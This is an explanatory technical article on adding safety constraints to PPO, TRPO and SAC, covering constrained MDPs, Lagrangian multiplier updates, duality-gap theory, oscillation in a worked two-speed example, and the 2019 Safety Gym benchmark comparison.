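# Adding safety constraints to PPO, TRPO and SAC: Lagrangian methods, changed objectives and changed updates

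## The constrained problem and the three base algorithms

In safe reinforcement learning, a program learns a task by trial and error and must keep some measure of harm below a limit. A warehouse robot, for example, should deliver many parcels and seldom bump into people. Much of the field adds the limit to existing algorithms that don't account for harm, usually Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) or Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). All three directly adjust the program's rule for choosing actions, a little at a time, which makes it fairly easy to see where a limit could be added.

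### Reinforcement learning in brief

The learning program, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a numerical reward and the next state. A run from start to finish is an episode. The policy $\pi$ is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Here it is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to increase the expected total reward per episode, $J_r(\pi)$. Theoretical work usually multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is just below 1, so that sums over infinitely long episodes stay finite.

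To improve a policy, an algorithm has to identify which actions did better than usual. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy, and let $V(s)$ be the average of $Q(s,a)$ over the policy's choices of action in that state. The advantage, $A_r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is positive when an action is better than the policy's average in that state. Since $Q$ and $V$ are not known exactly, the algorithms train another network, the critic, to predict future reward.

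The policy gradient turns advantages into a change of weights. Its most common estimator, as Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write it, is

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\hat A_r(s,a)\big],$$

an average over a batch of recorded steps. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the direction in which the weights must move to make the recorded action more likely, and the advantage decides whether to move that way or the opposite way, and how strongly. Collecting a batch is expensive, so it is tempting to take many steps on the same one. Schulman and colleagues warn that this often wrecks the policy. The advantages describe the old policy, and they stop being a good guide once the new one has moved far from it.

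### Adding a cost and a limit

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second signal. At every step the environment reports a cost as well as a reward, and the designer chooses a cost limit $d$. With $J_c(\pi)$ for the expected total cost per episode, the problem reads

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

A policy that meets the limit is called feasible. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces the formalism to Eitan Altman's 1999 work, which also showed that a linear program finds the best policy exactly for small problems with known dynamics. The algorithms here are for problems with huge state spaces, where the agent learns the dynamics only by acting.

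The constraint bounds only the average cost, so it guarantees less safety than it may seem to. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed the CMDP as the field's standard formalism and tested algorithms on Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks. The cost is 1 on any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise, episodes last 1,000 steps, and $d = 25$. A robot therefore satisfies the constraint if it does something unsafe on one step in forty, or if it spends one whole episode in forty inside a danger zone and incurs no cost in the others.

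Even the number 25 depends on whether costs are discounted. Ray and colleagues add up costs without discounting, while most of the theory discounts them. If a steady 2.5% of steps are unsafe, the undiscounted total over 1,000 steps is 25, but the discounted total with $\gamma = 0.99$ is about 2.5.

Some constraints are stricter than a limit on expected cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations, including a limit that total cost must respect with probability 1 (the target of a method named Sauté RL) and a limit that holds at every step. Some hazards need the latter, such as Kushwaha and colleagues' example of a robot arm whose motors are irreversibly damaged if the torque exceeds its maximum even once. A limit on expected cost can still be useful for rare events. With 0/1 costs and no discounting, the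 probability that an episode contains any unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so a limit of $d = 0.01$ guarantees that at least 99% of episodes have no unsafe steps, while a limit of 25 gives no such guarantee.

The averaged version became popular largely because it is convenient. Wachi and colleagues point out that expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so any method for estimating one works for the other, and a weighted sum of the two is itself an ordinary reinforcement learning objective.

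### The two-speed example

A toy problem small enough to solve by hand makes the methods easier to compare. The agent takes one action and the episode ends. "Fast" gives reward 1 and cost 1; "slow" gives reward 0.4 and cost 0. The cost limit is $d = 0.2$. There is only one state, so a single number describes the policy: $p$, the probability of "fast". Then

$$J_r = p\cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 0.4 = 0.4 + 0.6p, \qquad J_c = p.$$

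Return rises with $p$, and the limit caps $p$ at 0.2, so the best feasible policy is $p = 0.2$, with a return of $0.4 + 0.12 = 0.52$. Without the limit, the best policy is $p = 1$, with a return of 1 and a cost five times the allowed amount.

The best feasible policy is stochastic. An agent that always takes the same action has to choose "slow" and gets only 0.4. In ordinary reinforcement learning, some deterministic policy is always optimal if the agent sees the full state, but a constraint can make it better to mix actions, because a mixture can use up the cost allowance exactly. Even though the best policy here is feasible, one episode in five still incurs the full cost.

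### Why not just subtract a penalty from the reward?

Unsafe behaviour can also be discouraged without a constraint, by subtracting a penalty from the reward. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* page compares the two approaches using a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine before training, and if trips pay well enough, reckless driving may be the most profitable policy. With a constraint, the designer instead sets an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

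Ray and colleagues object to a fixed penalty for two reasons. First, the designer knows what level of safety is acceptable but cannot compute before training which penalty will produce it. A penalty that is too small gives an unsafe agent, and one that is too large may prevent the agent from learning anything. Second, even a penalty that leads to a safe final policy does not keep the agent within the limit during training.

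The two-speed example shows why a fixed fine is hard to tune. Suppose the designer subtracts a fine $w$ from the reward of "fast". The best policy is $p = 1$ if $w$ is below 0.6, because "fast" is still worth more than 0.4, and $p = 0$ if $w$ is above 0.6. At exactly 0.6, every value of $p$ scores the same, including all the infeasible ones, so no fixed fine makes $p = 0.2$ the only best policy. Tuning is easier in realistic tasks, because with thousands of states there are many points at which a slightly larger fine changes behaviour slightly. Some fine will usually bring the policy near the limit, but the designer has to train with a fine to find out whether it does.

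Ray and colleagues also argue that constraints fit the form of most safety requirements. There is usually a level of cost below which further reduction no longer makes a system meaningfully safer, and the limit $d$ specifies that level directly. A weighted sum of reward and cost includes no such level, so optimizing it still sacrifices reward to reduce cost further.

Their point about safety during training is weaker than it first sounds because, as they acknowledge, a constraint does not specify how to respect it while the agent is still exploring. The algorithm has to keep the agent within the constraint, and the algorithms differ a good deal in how well they do this.

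A more basic criticism comes from research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its users intend. The criticism is that constraints only move this problem from the reward function to the cost function. Much unsafe behaviour in reinforcement learning comes from reward functions that looked right but were wrong, and a person has to write the cost function as well. If it leaves out a hazard, the agent can satisfy the constraint and still be dangerous.

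Ray and colleagues reply that the two lines of work are compatible, because any technique that learns a reward function from human judgements can learn a cost function in the same way. They also conjecture that splitting the specification into "do" and "don't" makes the safety part easier to learn and reuse. A reward for assembling widgets is of little help in assembling something else, whereas a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it because they use only hand-written costs. The critics are right that a constraint is only as good as its cost function. But even if the harder problem of specifying that function stays open, the formalism is useful because it lets designers state the acceptable amount of a known hazard without guessing how to weigh it against reward.

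### TRPO: a limit on how far the policy moves

TRPO deals with the question of how far a policy can safely change on one batch of data ("safely" here meaning without losing reward). Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, start from an identity: the return of a new policy equals the return of the old one plus the old policy's advantages, added up along the states that the new policy visits. The new policy has not run yet, so those states are unknown. TRPO uses the states that the old policy visited instead, which gives the surrogate objective

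$$L(\theta) = \mathbb E_{s,a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}\,A_r(s,a)\right].$$

The fraction reweights each recorded action by how much more or less likely the new policy makes it. At the old policy, the surrogate and the true return have the same slope, so a small enough step that improves one also improves the other. The slope alone does not determine how small the step must be.

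For that, Schulman and colleagues prove a bound. It uses the KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. If $\hat J_r$ is the return that the surrogate predicts for the new policy, then

$$J_r(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge \hat J_r(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C\,\max_s D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

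where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage in absolute size. An algorithm that maximised the right-hand side at every update could never make the policy worse. It would also hardly move. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the constant $C$ is 39,600 times $A_{\max}$, and the penalty swamps everything else.

TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a limit. It maximises $L(\theta)$ subject to an average KL divergence of at most $\delta$, with $\delta = 0.01$ in all of the original experiments. The policies within that distance form the trust region. Each update then goes as follows:

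1. Run the current policy, record a batch, and estimate the advantages.
2. Approximate the surrogate by a straight line with gradient $g$, and the KL divergence by a quadratic, $\tfrac12 x^\top F x$, where $x$ is the change in weights and $F$ is the matrix of second derivatives (the Fisher information matrix).
3. Find the best direction, $x \approx F^{-1}g$, with the conjugate gradient method. This needs only products of $F$ with vectors, so the computer never has to store a matrix with one row and one column per weight. Ten iterations were enough.
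4. Scale the step to the edge of the trust region, by the factor $\sqrt{2\delta / x^\top F x}$.
5. Shrink the step until the actual surrogate, without the approximations, has improved and the actual KL divergence is within $\delta$.

Skipping the line search in step 5 occasionally produced a step that ruined the policy.

In the two-speed example, let the policy start at $p = 0.5$. Its return is 0.7, so the advantage of "fast" is $+0.3$ and that of "slow" is $-0.3$. The surrogate rewards any increase in $p$, and the KL limit of 0.01 stops the update at about $p = 0.57$. Further updates carry $p$ towards 1. (The example flatters the surrogate. With one state, the policy cannot change which states it visits, so the surrogate is exact. In longer tasks it is only an estimate, and this is the reason for having a trust region at all.)

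The proof does not fully cover the practical algorithm, which limits the average KL divergence rather than the maximum over states and uses estimated advantages where the theorem assumes exact ones. In experiments, though, TRPO learned every gait on simulated swimming, hopping and walking robots. The natural policy gradient, which uses the same direction but a fixed penalty coefficient instead of a KL limit, never got the hopper or the walker to move forward, even with the best step size from a sweep. This is slight evidence that a limit is easier to work with than a fixed penalty, though the experiments did not include safety costs. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) still uses the bound as the starting point for training agents based on language models.

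### PPO: a cheaper way to stay close

PPO aims at the same stability with nothing more than ordinary gradient steps. Write $\rho(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)$ for the probability ratio in TRPO's surrogate. PPO maximises

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb E}\Big[\min\big(\rho(\theta)\hat A_r,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_r\big)\Big],$$

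usually with $\epsilon = 0.2$. For an action with positive advantage, the objective grows as the action becomes more likely, until the ratio reaches 1.2, and is flat after that. For an action with negative advantage it grows as the action becomes less likely, until the ratio falls to 0.8. The minimum in the formula makes the clipping one-sided. If an update has pushed a good action's probability far down, the objective still counts the whole loss, and the gradient pulls the probability back up.

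Each PPO update collects a batch, estimates advantages, and then makes several passes over the batch in small random portions. It uses no matrix $F$, conjugate gradient or line search. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clipping as an approximation to a trust region. The approximation is loose because clipping removes the gain from moving further but does not prevent it. If the two-speed policy starts again at $p = 0.5$, both ratios reach their clipping points at $p = 0.6$, where the gradient vanishes. The next batch resets the ratios, and $p$ increases again.

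Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1. Without clipping or any penalty, the average was $-0.39$, worse than acting at random. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82. The best fixed KL penalty scored 0.72, and the best adaptive one, which doubles or halves its coefficient whenever the KL divergence gets too far from a target, scored 0.74. Some limit on how far each update moves the policy is clearly essential. The evidence for clipping in particular is weaker, because clipping at 0.3 scored only 0.70, below both of these KL penalties. PPO probably became popular as much for its simplicity as for its scores.

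### SAC: learning from stored experience

TRPO and PPO are on-policy: they learn from data of the current policy and throw each batch away after the update. SAC is off-policy. It stores every step, as a record of state, action, reward and next state, in a replay buffer, and draws random samples from the buffer for each update, including steps that much earlier policies took. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, also changed what the policy maximises:

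$$\sum_t \mathbb E\big[r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big].$$

The entropy $\mathcal H$ measures how random the policy is in a given state, and the temperature $\alpha$ sets the weight of the entropy bonus relative to the reward. The bonus keeps the agent trying different actions.

SAC trains two critics, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. For a stored step from $s$ to $s'$ it draws a fresh action $a'$ from the current policy and moves both critics towards the target

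$$r + \gamma\big(\min_i \bar Q_i(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\big),$$

where $\bar Q_i$ is a slowly moving average of critic $i$'s weights, for stability. Old data stay usable because the buffer supplies only what the environment did, and the current policy supplies the next action. The minimum is there because a policy trained against one noisy critic drifts towards actions whose value that critic overestimates. The policy network, or actor, then minimises $\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) - \min_i Q_i(s,a)$ over sampled states. Details vary between versions: the pseudocode in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long overview of the field, allows any number of critics and gives the actor their average.

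With two actions and one step, the policy that maximises SAC's objective has a closed form. In the two-speed example it is $p = 1/(1+e^{-0.6/\alpha})$, which gives 0.95 at $\alpha = 0.2$. Raising the temperature lowers $p$, but never below 0.5, which is two and a half times the limit, so SAC's entropy term cannot enforce the constraint in this example.

A good temperature $\alpha$ depends on the scale of the rewards, and a bad one can spoil training. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore maximise reward subject to a minimum average entropy, and treat the temperature as the Lagrange multiplier for that constraint. The temperature rises when the policy's entropy is below the minimum and falls when it is above. The method alternates single gradient steps on the policy and on $\alpha$. This is proven to converge for convex problems. Training neural networks is not a convex problem, but Haarnoja and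 colleagues found that the method worked in practice.

Reusing data helps most when data are slow to collect. Using SAC, a small four-legged robot learned to walk in 160,000 steps, about two hours of real-world training with no simulation. SAC also learned considerably faster than PPO on the harder simulated tasks.

### Three places to put the constraint

A Lagrangian method learns a multiplier on cost, $\lambda$, alongside the policy, raising it while $J_c$ exceeds $d$ and lowering it while $J_c$ is below $d$. A changed-objective method changes what the policy maximises so that the objective accounts for the limit without a learned multiplier. A changed-update method changes how each step is computed so that the new policy satisfies, at least approximately, both the cost limit and the limit on KL divergence.

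These categories overlap. Lagrangian methods limit harm by adjusting a penalty coefficient during training, but the other methods can use penalty coefficients too. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), the best-known changed-update method, builds on TRPO's trust region, yet Ray and colleagues describe it as computing a penalty coefficient from scratch at every update. A changed objective can include a penalty whose coefficient the designer sets by hand. Adjustable coefficients were also in use in the base algorithms before safety constraints were added. SAC's temperature is the coefficient for an entropy constraint, and the adaptive KL coefficient in the PPO experiments serves to limit policy change.

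## PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian learn the penalty for unsafe behaviour during training instead of fixing it beforehand. Each adds one number to its base algorithm, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which is the penalty per unit of cost.

### From a limit to a price

The underlying idea, Lagrangian relaxation, is standard in optimization. It moves the constraint into the objective:

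$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The problem $\max_\pi \min_{\lambda\ge 0} L$ has the same solution as the constrained problem. For a feasible policy, the bracket is zero or negative, so $\lambda = 0$ minimizes $L$ and $L$ equals the return $J_r$. For an infeasible policy, the bracket is positive, so increasing $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without bound.

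Algorithms tackle the problem in the opposite order, $\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\max_\pi L$. For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is constant and the rest of $L$ is the expected total of $r - \lambda c$, so maximising $L$ over policies is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a modified reward. PPO or TRPO can work on it unchanged. The maximum, $D(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$, is the dual function. It is never below the best feasible return, and it is convex in $\lambda$, so moving $\lambda$ downhill on $D$ leads to its minimum. Textbooks call this dual ascent because they usually start from a minimisation problem, where the signs are reversed.

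In the two-speed example,

$$L = 0.4 + 0.6p - \lambda(p - 0.2) = 0.4 + 0.2\lambda + (0.6 - \lambda)\,p.$$

If $\lambda$ is below 0.6, $p = 1$ is best and $D(\lambda) = 1 - 0.8\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above 0.6, $p = 0$ is best and $D(\lambda) = 0.4 + 0.2\lambda$. So $D$ is smallest at $\lambda^* = 0.6$, where it equals 0.52, the return of the best feasible policy, $p = 0.2$. The multiplier $\lambda^*$ is also the rate at which the best feasible return rises with the limit, so raising the limit by 0.01 would raise that return by 0.006.

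Finding $D(\lambda)$ exactly would mean training a policy to completion at every price. Practical methods take a small step on each variable in turn:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\big(J_r - \lambda J_c\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big).$$

The derivative of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_c - d)$, so a gradient descent step adds $\eta(J_c - d)$ to $\lambda$. Without the maximum with 0, $\lambda$ would become negative if $J_c$ stayed below the limit $d$ for long, and the agent would then earn reward for increasing $J_c$.

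### One update in practice

SafePO and OmniSafe are two open-source libraries of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, and both document their versions in detail. An update of PPO-Lagrangian goes roughly like this:

1. Run the current policy, record rewards and costs, and average the total cost of the episodes.
2. Compare that average with $d$ and move $\lambda$.
3. Estimate the reward advantage $A_r$ with the usual critic, and the cost advantage $A_c$ with a cost critic, a second network that predicts future cost.
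4. Combine the two into $A = (A_r - \lambda A_c)/(1+\lambda)$.
5. Make the usual clipped PPO update with $A$ in place of $A_r$, and train both critics.

TRPO-Lagrangian replaces the clipped update in step 5 with TRPO's trust-region step. In OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the explanation puts the $\lambda$ update after the policy update, but the list of function calls puts it before. The order only affects whether the policy reflects a new $\lambda$ one batch sooner or later.

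The formula in step 4 comes from SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*. The weights on reward and cost, $1/(1+\lambda)$ and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, add up to 1, so a larger $\lambda$ shifts weight towards cost without inflating the advantages. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ matters for PPO, where larger advantages mean larger gradients, but makes no difference to TRPO, which rescales every step to the edge of the trust region. In the two-speed example at $p = 0.5$, "fast" has a reward advantage of 0.3 and a cost advantage of 0.5, so the combined advantage is $(0.3 - 0.5\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$, which is positive below $\lambda = 0.6$ and negative above it.

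SafePO updates $\lambda$ with Adam, the optimizer that most deep learning code uses for network weights, instead of the formula above. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. On the first step these are equal in size, so $\lambda$ changes by the learning rate. SafePO's example values are a limit of 25, an initial $\lambda$ of 0.001, a learning rate of 0.035 and an observed average cost of 50. With these values, Adam's first step raises $\lambda$ to $0.001 + 0.035 = 0.036$, whereas the formula would raise it to $0.001 + 0.035 \times 25 = 0.876$.

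| | Plain gradient step | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Change in $\lambda$ | 0.875 | about 0.035 |
| New $\lambda$ | 0.876 | about 0.036 |
| Weight on cost in the combined advantage | 47% | 3.5% |

If the cost stays at 50, Adam needs 25 updates to reach the multiplier that the plain rule reaches in one. At the 20,000 steps per update in OmniSafe's example settings, that means about half a million more steps of behaviour with too low a multiplier. But Adam also protects against large jumps. An average cost of 250 would raise the multiplier to about 7.9 in one step under the plain rule, whereas Adam's first step is the same size for a cost of 26 as for a cost of 250.

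Adam also averages past gradients, so $\lambda$ can change direction late. With Adam's usual settings, if the cost has been 25 above the limit for a long time and then drops to 25 below, $\lambda$ keeps rising for another six updates.

All this is easy to miss when reading the code. OmniSafe (2023) lets the user name any PyTorch optimizer, applies it to the loss $-\lambda(J_c - d)$, and then clamps $\lambda$ at zero. The comment in the same function gives the plain rule, which is correct only if the user picks plain gradient descent. Anyone who copies a learning rate from a paper into a library should check which rule each uses.

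OmniSafe's documentation warns that a large initial $\lambda$ or learning rate can leave the agent with little reward, while small ones can leave it over the limit. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) still describes the method's effectiveness as depending crucially on $\lambda$. The method removes the need to guess a fixed $\lambda$, but the designer now has to choose how fast $\lambda$ should change.

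### What the proofs guarantee

When max-min is swapped for min-max, the minimum of $D$ can be strictly greater than the best feasible return. The difference is called the duality gap, and when it is positive, the optimal multiplier belongs to a different problem from the one the designer posed. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the gap is zero for CMDPs if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy strictly satisfies the constraints (Slater's condition).

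This is surprising because return is not a concave function of the policy, and the usual theorems need concavity. The proof instead describes a policy by how often it visits each state-action pair. Return and cost are both linear in these frequencies, and any weighted average of two policies' frequencies can be produced by another policy. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the cost limit, which is enough to close the duality gap.

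This result depends on allowing stochastic policies. If the two-speed agent could use only deterministic policies, the best feasible return would be 0.4, but the minimum of $D$ would still be 0.52, leaving a gap of 0.12.

For neural networks the gap is small but not zero. If a network can approximate any policy to within an error $\epsilon$, Paternain and colleagues bound the gap by a constant times $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that fraction is $100\epsilon$. They also point out that in real systems, policy networks for continuous actions usually output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they cannot approximate every policy as the bound requires. For instance, a policy that outputs a single bell curve over speeds cannot choose "fast" one time in five and "slow" otherwise.

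Their convergence theorem further assumes that, for every value of the Lagrange multiplier, the learning algorithm gets within a fixed distance of the best policy for that value. In a small test, an agent on a grid had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When the researchers found the best route exactly for each multiplier value, the duality gap fell to almost zero. With a single policy gradient step per value, the gap shrank more slowly, and their theory predicts only that it gets close to zero.

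PPO-Lagrangian doesn't wait for the policy to converge before it changes the price. The usual justification is a two-timescale argument, which Vivek Borkar applied to constrained problems in 2005. Let $\alpha_k$ be the policy's step size at update $k$ and $\eta_k$ the multiplier's. The argument requires

$$\sum_k \alpha_k = \sum_k \eta_k = \infty, \qquad \sum_k \big(\alpha_k^2 + \eta_k^2\big) < \infty, \qquad \frac{\eta_k}{\alpha_k} \to 0.$$

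Step sizes of $\alpha_k = k^{-0.6}$ and $\eta_k = 1/k$ would satisfy these conditions. The infinite sums let both variables move as far as necessary, and the finite sum of squares makes the effect of the noise vanish. Because $\lambda$ changes more and more slowly relative to the policy, the policy has time to adapt almost fully to each value of $\lambda$, and $\lambda$ behaves as if it were moving downhill on $D$.

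*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) extended the argument to three learning speeds, with the critic learning faster than the policy and the policy faster than $\lambda$. Its algorithm, RCPO, trains one critic on the penalised reward $r - \lambda c$, while PPO-Lagrangian in the two libraries trains separate critics for reward and cost. A single critic is simpler, but its target changes whenever $\lambda$ does.

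RCPO provably converges to a feasible policy if every local minimum of the discounted cost that the critic learns is itself feasible. This strong assumption means that an agent that only tried to reduce that cost could never get stuck above the limit. Tessler and colleagues concede that RCPO may settle on an infeasible policy if the assumption fails. Even when it holds, the theorem does not guarantee the highest possible return.

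The RCPO experiments give decent evidence that learning $\lambda$ works better than fixing it in advance. They compared RCPO with several fixed values of $\lambda$ on six simulated robots, all trained with PPO under a limit of 25% on average motor torque. A fixed $\lambda$ of 0.1 worked well on the Ant robot, where it reached a reward of 1,012 against RCPO's 1,032, with both within the limit. On HalfCheetah, the same fixed value cut the reward to about zero, while RCPO reached 1,547. On Swimmer, the fixed value left torque at 33%, above the limit.

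RCPO finished slightly above the limit on three of the six robots, and on Walker2d a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.1 did better on both measures. RCPO also needed a learning rate for $\lambda$ of 0.0000005, which decayed further during training, to avoid oscillations.

None of these theorems limits the cost of the policies produced during training. Achiam (2021) notes in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the proofs rely on updating the multiplier slowly, which implies that many policies may violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. Common practice also departs from the conditions of the proofs. For example, a constant learning rate violates the requirement that the squared learning rates have a finite sum.

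### Circling the solution

Training can also alternate between policies without ever producing the best feasible one, as the two-speed example shows. Suppose that training finds the best policy for each value of $\lambda$, that $\eta = 0.1$, and that $\lambda$ is now 0.59. The best policy is $p = 1$, its cost is 0.8 above the limit, and $\lambda$ rises to 0.67. Now $p = 0$ is best, and $\lambda$ falls by 0.02 per update, returning to 0.59 after four updates. Over the five updates, the average cost is 0.2 and the average return is 0.52, the same as for the best feasible policy, but at each update the agent either always goes fast, at five times the permitted cost, or always goes slow.

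This is an instance of a general result. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) showed in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that dual methods need not converge to an optimal policy. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and no fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that it learns to do so. They proved that if $\lambda$ keeps changing and the agent keeps switching to the best policy for the current $\lambda$, its long-run behaviour meets the constraints and is nearly optimal. This guarantee does not hold if one stops at some update and keeps that policy. They therefore give the policy $\lambda$ as an extra input and continue updating $\lambda$ after training.

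Small steps on the policy don't remove the problem. Let the two-speed agent follow the gradient directly, with a rate of 0.1 for both variables:

$$p \leftarrow p + 0.1\,(0.6 - \lambda), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + 0.1\,(p - 0.2)\big),$$

where $p$ stays between 0 and 1. Starting from $p = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0$, the updates run as follows:

| Update | $p$ (also the cost) | $\lambda$ |
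|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 26 | 0.26 | 1.28 |
| 30 | 0 | 1.24 |
| 63 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 78 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 94 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

At update 11, $\lambda$ has just passed 0.6, so $p$ begins to fall. But the cost is still more than four times the limit, so $\lambda$ keeps rising for another 15 updates. By update 30, $\lambda$ is about twice what it should be and the agent always goes slow. $\lambda$ then takes 33 more updates to come down. After that, $p$ and $\lambda$ circle around $p = 0.2$, $\lambda = 0.6$ about once every 63 updates. The probability of "fast" swings between 0 and 0.4, and the cost is above the limit about half the time.

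Updating $\lambda$ more slowly relative to the policy makes the oscillations in $\lambda$ smaller, but not those in $p$. The standard two-timescale argument doesn't apply because it assumes that the best policy changes smoothly with $\lambda$, and in this example the best policy jumps from $p = 1$ to $p = 0$ at $\lambda = 0.6$.

Realistic tasks usually have less abrupt jumps, since a slightly higher $\lambda$ changes behaviour in only some of the many states, but oscillation still occurs. Achiam shows a run in which a four-legged robot presses buttons under a cost limit of 200, and both the cost and $\lambda$ oscillate throughout training. As in the table, $\lambda$ peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. This is because $\lambda$ adds up past violations, so it is highest when the violation has just ended. Achiam's remedy, PID control, makes $\lambda$ also respond to the current cost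 and its trend.

Theorists have looked for methods whose final policy is good, not only the average over training. In an experiment in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), a standard method oscillated, so its final policy violated the constraint, while two modified methods approached a nearly optimal policy. One of them adds a regularisation term that damps the oscillation. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) analyses a Lagrangian with an entropy bonus similar to the one in SAC.

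### Safety Gym and the 2019 comparison

PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian owe much of their standing as baselines to the experiments Ray and colleagues ran when they introduced Safety Gym. The suite has three robots. Point moves on a plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels, which it must coordinate even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it must learn to walk before it can complete a task.

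Each robot has three tasks: reach a series of goal positions (Goal), press the highlighted button (Button), or push a box to a target (Push). The dangers depend on the task and include marked areas that the robot must not enter, fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects and wrong buttons. Each of the nine robot-task pairs has a version with no dangers, one with some and one with many. The two versions with dangers make 18 constrained environments in total. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the robot cannot memorise a safe route.

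Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms with the cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode: plain PPO and TRPO, their Lagrangian versions, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which builds that limit into TRPO's step. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps in batches of 30,000, or about 333 policy updates, and Doggo trained for 100 million steps in batches of 60,000. Each combination ran with three random seeds. The researchers tuned the settings by hand and cautioned that each algorithm might be able to do better.

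They reported three metrics, each relative to plain PPO in the same environment:

- Return is the average total reward per episode at the end of training.
- Violation is the amount by which the final cost exceeds the limit, divided by the same excess for PPO. A run below the limit scores 0.
- Cost rate is the average cost per step over the whole of training, so it also counts the harm done while learning.

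Averaged over the 18 environments, the results were:

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

If plain PPO ended a task with a cost of 125, a violation score of 0.026 would correspond to a cost of 27.6, and CPO's score of 0.593 to a cost of 84. The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit in almost every environment, while CPO exceeded it in nearly all of them. Achiam attributes CPO's violations to errors in its estimate of how each step will change the cost.

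OpenAI called the Lagrangian methods "surprisingly better than CPO" because the paper that introduced CPO had reported the opposite. Achiam was the lead author of that paper and co-authored the Safety Gym study, so a bias in favour of CPO is unlikely to explain the result.

Whether "better" is the right word depends on how firm the limit is. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that keeps it, so CPO ranks lower despite its much higher return. This rule is reasonable if 25 is a real safety requirement. A designer willing to accept a cost of 40 for twice the return might choose differently, but should probably set the limit at 40 instead.

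The Lagrangian methods earned between a quarter and a third of PPO's return, and much less in environments with many dangers, where PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.126, compared with 0.354 in those with some. Some loss is inevitable, since plain PPO earns part of its reward by driving through the dangers. The experiment cannot separate this loss from the effect of poor learning, because nobody knows the highest return possible within the safety constraints in these environments.

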